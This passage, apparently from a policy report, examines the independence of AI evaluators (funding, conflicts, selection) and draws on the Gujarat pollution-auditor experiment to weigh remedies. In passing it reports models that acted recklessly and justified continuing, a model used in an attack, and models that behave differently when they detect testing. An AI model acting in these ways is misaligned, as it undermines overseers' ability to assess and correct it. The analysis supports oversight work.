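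METR appears to have published no findings from the inquiry by early December. An eight-week inquiry starting at the announcement would have ended in November, but METR may have started later or asked for more time, so the delay is not evidence that Anthropic has blocked anything. For now, the public has only Anthropic's own assessment, which is frank. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but now says that its models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

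In a letter about the first three incidents, released by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress had already asked whether Anthropic would commit to publishing METR's findings in full, and by what date. Without a date, outsiders can't tell whether a report is slow or blocked.

### Reports that never appeared

Every case above ended, or may still end, in a published report. The public record would probably look much the same if a company had blocked a report or persuaded an evaluator to drop its main finding. It would probably not show that a company had refused to be evaluated, either, unless the evaluator was free to mention the refusal.

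METR lists 15 reports on its evaluations of particular models since March 2023, 12 of them produced in partnership with developers. The other three had no company involvement and cover models that anyone can download and test, made by the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR can't download unreleased models from Anthropic or OpenAI, so what it can report about them depends on whether the companies agree to take part.

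The sample is also very small. METR has said that company review left its main conclusions intact in five reports: the 2025 pilot review, the Frontier Risk Report, the Hugging Face investigation, the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, and the November assessment. Even if companies forced a change of conclusion in one report out of five, there would still be about a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of seeing five unaffected reports in a row. That calculation also assumes the reports were selected at random, but only those that survived review are available to count.

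Nearly all of this evidence also comes from METR, which is well known and has worked with both companies for years. Anthropic or OpenAI would attract attention by censoring METR. They might treat a small evaluator on its first assignment quite differently, and Anthropic has said it keeps a right to approve reports by newcomers.

Drug trials had a similar problem, because companies tended to publish the successful ones. Part of the remedy was to register each trial before anyone knew the result, so that people would notice a missing report. Evaluators could do the same by announcing each assessment's question, start date and expected publication date. Anthropic's September announcement did part of this for METR's inquiry, so people know to ask about the outcome.

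## Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them and whether to use the same evaluator again. This power could matter more than any right to edit, because it can affect the whole report without leaving anything to disclose, while a redaction affects one passage and the evaluator can often tell readers about it. A public register of assessments would reveal a report that never appeared, but not a strict evaluator whom the company never hired.

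### How the evaluators earn their living

Accenture has the most conventional arrangement, since its client pays it. Stanciuc reported that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture's staff would attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses and would also assess the models' alignment and test their safeguards. Accenture is also a major customer of Anthropic, and no other company had a larger deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

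Anthropic's October criteria for independence rule out equity in the company and dependence on it. Accenture is not dependent in the sense that it is big enough to survive the loss of any one client. But the team doing the evaluation would lose its budget if Anthropic ended the contract, and many of Accenture's programmers use Anthropic's product at work. Anthropic announced the Accenture deal on the day the AI Evaluator Forum published its letter, and the deal seems to break the letter's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the company they evaluate.

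Anthropic said it was paying directly because no pooled or government fund existed yet. That is a fair reason to do so temporarily, but five years is a long time for a temporary arrangement.

METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access to their models and free tokens, the units they use to meter model use. METR also uses these tokens for its own research and engineering, so it benefits from them beyond the assessments. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

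With that much money from elsewhere, METR can refuse payment from Anthropic, so it has no fee to lose by criticising the company. But it could still lose access to unreleased Claude models, which only Anthropic can provide. METR has acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies influenced its *Frontier Risk Report*.

Transluce gets a large share of its money from people who work for the companies it might evaluate. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, employees of Anthropic gave 32 percent of its revenue in 2025, and employees of OpenAI gave 6 percent. These donations were personal and unrestricted, and the companies themselves gave nothing. Transluce may accept payment for evaluations if it discloses the payment, but it had done no paid evaluations by early November.

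Donors who give without conditions have less influence than a client with a contract. Still, Transluce is assessing OpenAI after a year in which staff at OpenAI's main competitor gave Transluce five times as much as OpenAI's staff did. A reader could suspect Transluce of being too kind to OpenAI or too harsh. The share of money connected to AI companies may also be higher than 38 percent, because Transluce counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. Someone who left Anthropic with valuable shares and donated a month later would not count.

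Goodfire reportedly turned down OpenAI's interest in buying it. But OpenAI is its client and might make another offer, and Goodfire's investors will want a return, so Goodfire has a strong reason to please OpenAI. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has its stake, OpenAI has let a company partly owned by its main competitor study its training runs. Nothing shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

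### What the conflict rules miss

The forum's standard for evaluators, AEF-1, has a conflict-of-interest checklist. One question is whether anyone working on an evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman objects that someone who left the company last month, or is waiting for a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no.

One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and METR answered no to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the job talks, so METR was more open than the checklist required. But readers still can't tell how much the prospect of a job affected the evaluator's work. METR could have avoided the problem by taking the evaluator off the project when the talks began.

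Scientific journals usually ask authors to disclose recent competing interests as well as current ones. *PNAS*, a leading American journal, counts those from the 48 months before a paper is submitted. A similar disclosure rule for AI evaluators would exclude nobody, but a ban on evaluators with ties that recent would be impractical. ChatGPT has existed for only about four years, so a ban would exclude many of the people who know how such models work.

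American heart specialists have a compromise that might suit a small field better. If a member of a panel writing guidelines has ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion, that member can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, an evaluator who recently worked at OpenAI could explain how its systems work and leave the conclusions to colleagues.

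The medical rule also covers competitors, while AI evaluators' rules tend to be more lenient about them. AEF-1 forbids the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator. It does not expressly forbid a competitor from doing so, though it requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake. Transluce bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer, including through a spouse or dependent, from evaluating that developer's systems. Transluce may take further steps in particular cases, but under this minimum rule, someone who owns many Anthropic shares could evaluate OpenAI.

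OpenAI's protocols for the pilot include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which are waits between two jobs. Making assessors wait before joining a competitor protects OpenAI's secrets, but only a wait before joining OpenAI makes them more independent of the company, because it stops them from writing a lenient report and starting a well-paid job there soon afterward.

Some ties are hard to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR's staff would often have to step aside under the rules for accountants, which generally treat having lived with or dated the people being audited as a conflict of interest. Gyges wrote this four days after Amodei's essay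 and concluded unequivocally that METR is not a meaningful check on Anthropic.

The comparison with accountants is fair, but an accountant who steps aside is easier to replace than an AI evaluator, because thousands of others can do the job. Gyges's stronger argument is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Better conflict-of-interest rules would not change that, since an evaluator with no friends at the company and no shares in it would still need the company's permission to evaluate it again.

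### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when clients choose and pay their auditors comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants that could pollute heavily to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions in three seasons of the year and reported to both the plant and the regulator. The written rules were strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

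In practice, a plant could look for an auditor who would give it a good report cheaply. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

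The researchers studied all 473 plants that qualified for audits in two industrial regions. They randomly chose 233 of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
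- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned more.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers also ordered surprise checks at some of these plants to measure how accurate the old system was.

Auditors hired by the plants reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat checks found that 59 percent did. The auditors reported readings just under the limit, where they would attract little attention, for 73 percent of plants. The repeat checks found such readings at only 19 percent. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings wrongly showed a plant to be within the limit.

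Under the new system, false passes fell by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. So at least part of the improvement came from the same firms reporting more honestly when their clients could no longer choose, pay or dismiss them.

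The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants account for part of this fall, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily have been chance.

The regulator's behaviour explains these results. It seldom closed a plant or cut off its electricity for slightly exceeding a limit, but it did so or threatened to in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. The dirtiest plants cleaned up because they had the most to fear from an honest report, while plants slightly over the limit changed little.

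### More business, more bias

Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, have a similar problem. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors who used the ratings paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

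If a client's influence over its evaluator grows with the amount of business between them, Anthropic's deal with Accenture is more worrying than a small fee to a nonprofit would be, because Accenture has a billion-dollar programme and a large commercial relationship to protect.

Duflo and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of a single rating agency. The agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did, and the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. A large firm such as Accenture could similarly separate the people who evaluate Claude from those who manage the firm's business with Anthropic. That would help, though the firm's leaders would still be responsible for both groups.

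### What carries over to AI

Evidence from Gujarat considerably supports the view that choosing the evaluator matters more than editing the report. Auditors sent their findings to both the plant and the regulator, and a plant had little need to change a report when it could choose an auditor who would write the one it wanted. Nobody had to ask explicitly for a false reading, because auditors knew that a reputation for leniency would bring in work.

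However, the experiment can't show that editing rights are harmless, because plants under the new system could not redact their readings before the regulator saw them. If they could have, honest auditors might have made much less difference. An AI evaluator chosen by an independent body would still need the right to publish its conclusions.

The figure of 29 percent doesn't apply here either. Many of Gujarat's auditors competed on price and sold reports that they, their clients and the regulator all considered unreliable. METR, by contrast, would lose most of its value to everyone, including Anthropic, if readers stopped believing it. It also has some evidence that criticism need not end a relationship, because Anthropic gave it more access in October after METR's harsh review in May. But outsiders can't see which evaluators Anthropic considered and rejected.

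Duflo and colleagues think auditors in markets with few competitors have better incentives, because each has more of a reputation to protect. They add that recent American history suggests reputation is not enough without oversight. AI evaluation is an extreme case of a market with few competitors. In Gujarat, 42 firms audited the plants in the first year of the experiment, and auditors offered to audit more plants than the new system had available. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members, and they are not interchangeable. For example, it would make no sense to choose at random between Apollo Research and SecureBio to test whether a model could help someone make a virus.

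AI evaluators also have no agreed pass mark. Gujarat's limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so the researchers could count how often an auditor wrongly reported a plant as below it. METR has called the risk from some Claude models "very low but not negligible". Nobody can show that this is a false pass, because no one has defined how low the risk must be or how to measure it. An evaluator that wanted to please a company could choose a milder adjective or give more weight to the reassuring parts of ambiguous evidence, without inventing a number, and might believe it was being fair.

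Repeating the measurement is also much harder. An engineering college could sample a plant's chimney ten days after the auditor did, but ten days after an evaluation an AI company may have trained the model further or replaced it. OpenAI had already deactivated the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack when investigators wanted to question it. A model may also behave differently the second time if it detects that it is being tested.

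Much of the evidence is also private. Without Anthropic's help, a second evaluator could not check the unpublished checklist answers that METR used in its 2025 review.

The last difference is that Gujarat's regulator could shut plants down. The dirtiest plants reduced their pollution for that reason, and even accurate audits did little where the regulator was unlikely to act. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI currently faces a regulator with that power, so more honest evaluations might not make their models safer.

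### Comparing the remedies

Each of the usual remedies takes away a different part of the client's power.

| Remedy | What the company would lose | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | The power to reward or punish an evaluator with money | Choose the evaluator and refuse it access |
| Assignment by a third party | The power to choose a lenient evaluator | Limit access, or reject staff on security grounds |
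| Rotation | A long relationship with one evaluator | Choose a lenient successor |
| Repeat checks | Confidence that nobody will notice a lenient report | Limit what the second evaluator sees |

Anthropic says it would prefer pooled funding to paying Accenture itself. If five AI companies each paid $40 million a year into a fund, the total would be $200 million a year, the same as Anthropic's billion dollars spread over five years. If one company then left in anger, the evaluators would lose a fifth of their income, whereas an evaluator with a single client would lose all of it. A compulsory levy would be safer still, because no company could leave.

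The researchers in Gujarat raised the money for the pool themselves, so their study doesn't show that a pool paid for by the audited companies would work. A pool would do little for METR, which already works without fees and depends on companies for access. It would help Transluce more, because money from the pool could replace donations from employees of companies Transluce may evaluate. Anthropic could act without waiting for its competitors by giving the money it plans to spend on Accenture's work to an independent foundation, which would choose the evaluators.

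**Assignment by a third party** would most directly address the risk that a company chooses a lenient evaluator. A public body or a panel of independent researchers could match evaluators to questions. A lottery like Gujarat's would rarely make sense, because evaluators have different skills. The company would need a right to object, for example to a firm partly owned by a competitor, but it should have to give the panel its reasons. Otherwise it could reject candidates until it got the evaluator it wanted.

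OpenAI has the right to approve each member of an assessor's staff. Rejecting staff could defeat the purpose in the same way, so the panel should also be able to review those rejections.

**Rotation.** An evaluator who has to leave after a few years has less time to grow close to the company, and its successor may notice what it missed. But rotation looks weak on its own. Gujarat's auditors had to give up a plant after three years, and 29 percent of their readings were still false passes, probably because the plant also chose the next auditor. When the US Congress was reforming financial auditing in 2002, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of compulsory rotation, but Congress did not adopt it.

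Rotation would also be time-consuming in AI, where a new team might need months to learn how a company trains and monitors its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms longer than a year for complex audits. Even then, a company with only three suitable evaluators would soon return to the first, which would therefore have strong reason to leave on good terms. The proposed ban on working at two companies at once would make this problem worse, because an evaluator with only one client has more to lose by upsetting it.

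A second team can check an audit by scoring the same transcripts, reading the same training records and judging whether the first team's conclusions follow from them, though it can't rerun a conversation with an employee. For this, companies would have to keep the relevant checkpoints and logs for a year or two, in secure storage if necessary.

Random checks are better at catching a habit of leniency than a single lenient judgement. Suppose an evaluator reaches ten conclusions and a second team examines two at random. If the evaluator has softened one, the second team has a 20 percent chance of picking it. If the evaluator has softened five, the chance of picking at least one is about 78 percent. The second team must also recognise a softened conclusion, and honest experts will sometimes disagree. Both teams should therefore publish their reasons, so that readers don't mistake every disagreement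 for bias.

The remedies depend on one another. Duflo and colleagues argue that auditors who were paid more but not checked might have kept the money and changed nothing, or passed some of it back to the plant. If auditors had been checked but not assigned to plants, they would still have had a reason to be lenient, since plants would have chosen whom to rehire. If they had been assigned but not paid enough, they couldn't have afforded the measurements. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed.

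There is some evidence on the accuracy bonus, since reported pollution at the assigned plants jumped when the bonus began in the second year. But AI companies would find the bonus the hardest part to copy, because rewarding accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with the report. Paying evaluators for each problem they found would give them a reason to exaggerate, and the September letter rules out any payment that depends on findings.

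The easiest part to copy may be that the plants could not dismiss an auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI could promise an evaluator access for a fixed term, perhaps three years, and agree to end it early only for a breach of security or confidentiality that an independent person had confirmed. Each company would still choose its first evaluator, and the evaluator might become more cautious near the end of the term. But for most of the term, it could publish an unwelcome conclusion without risking the access it needed for its next report.
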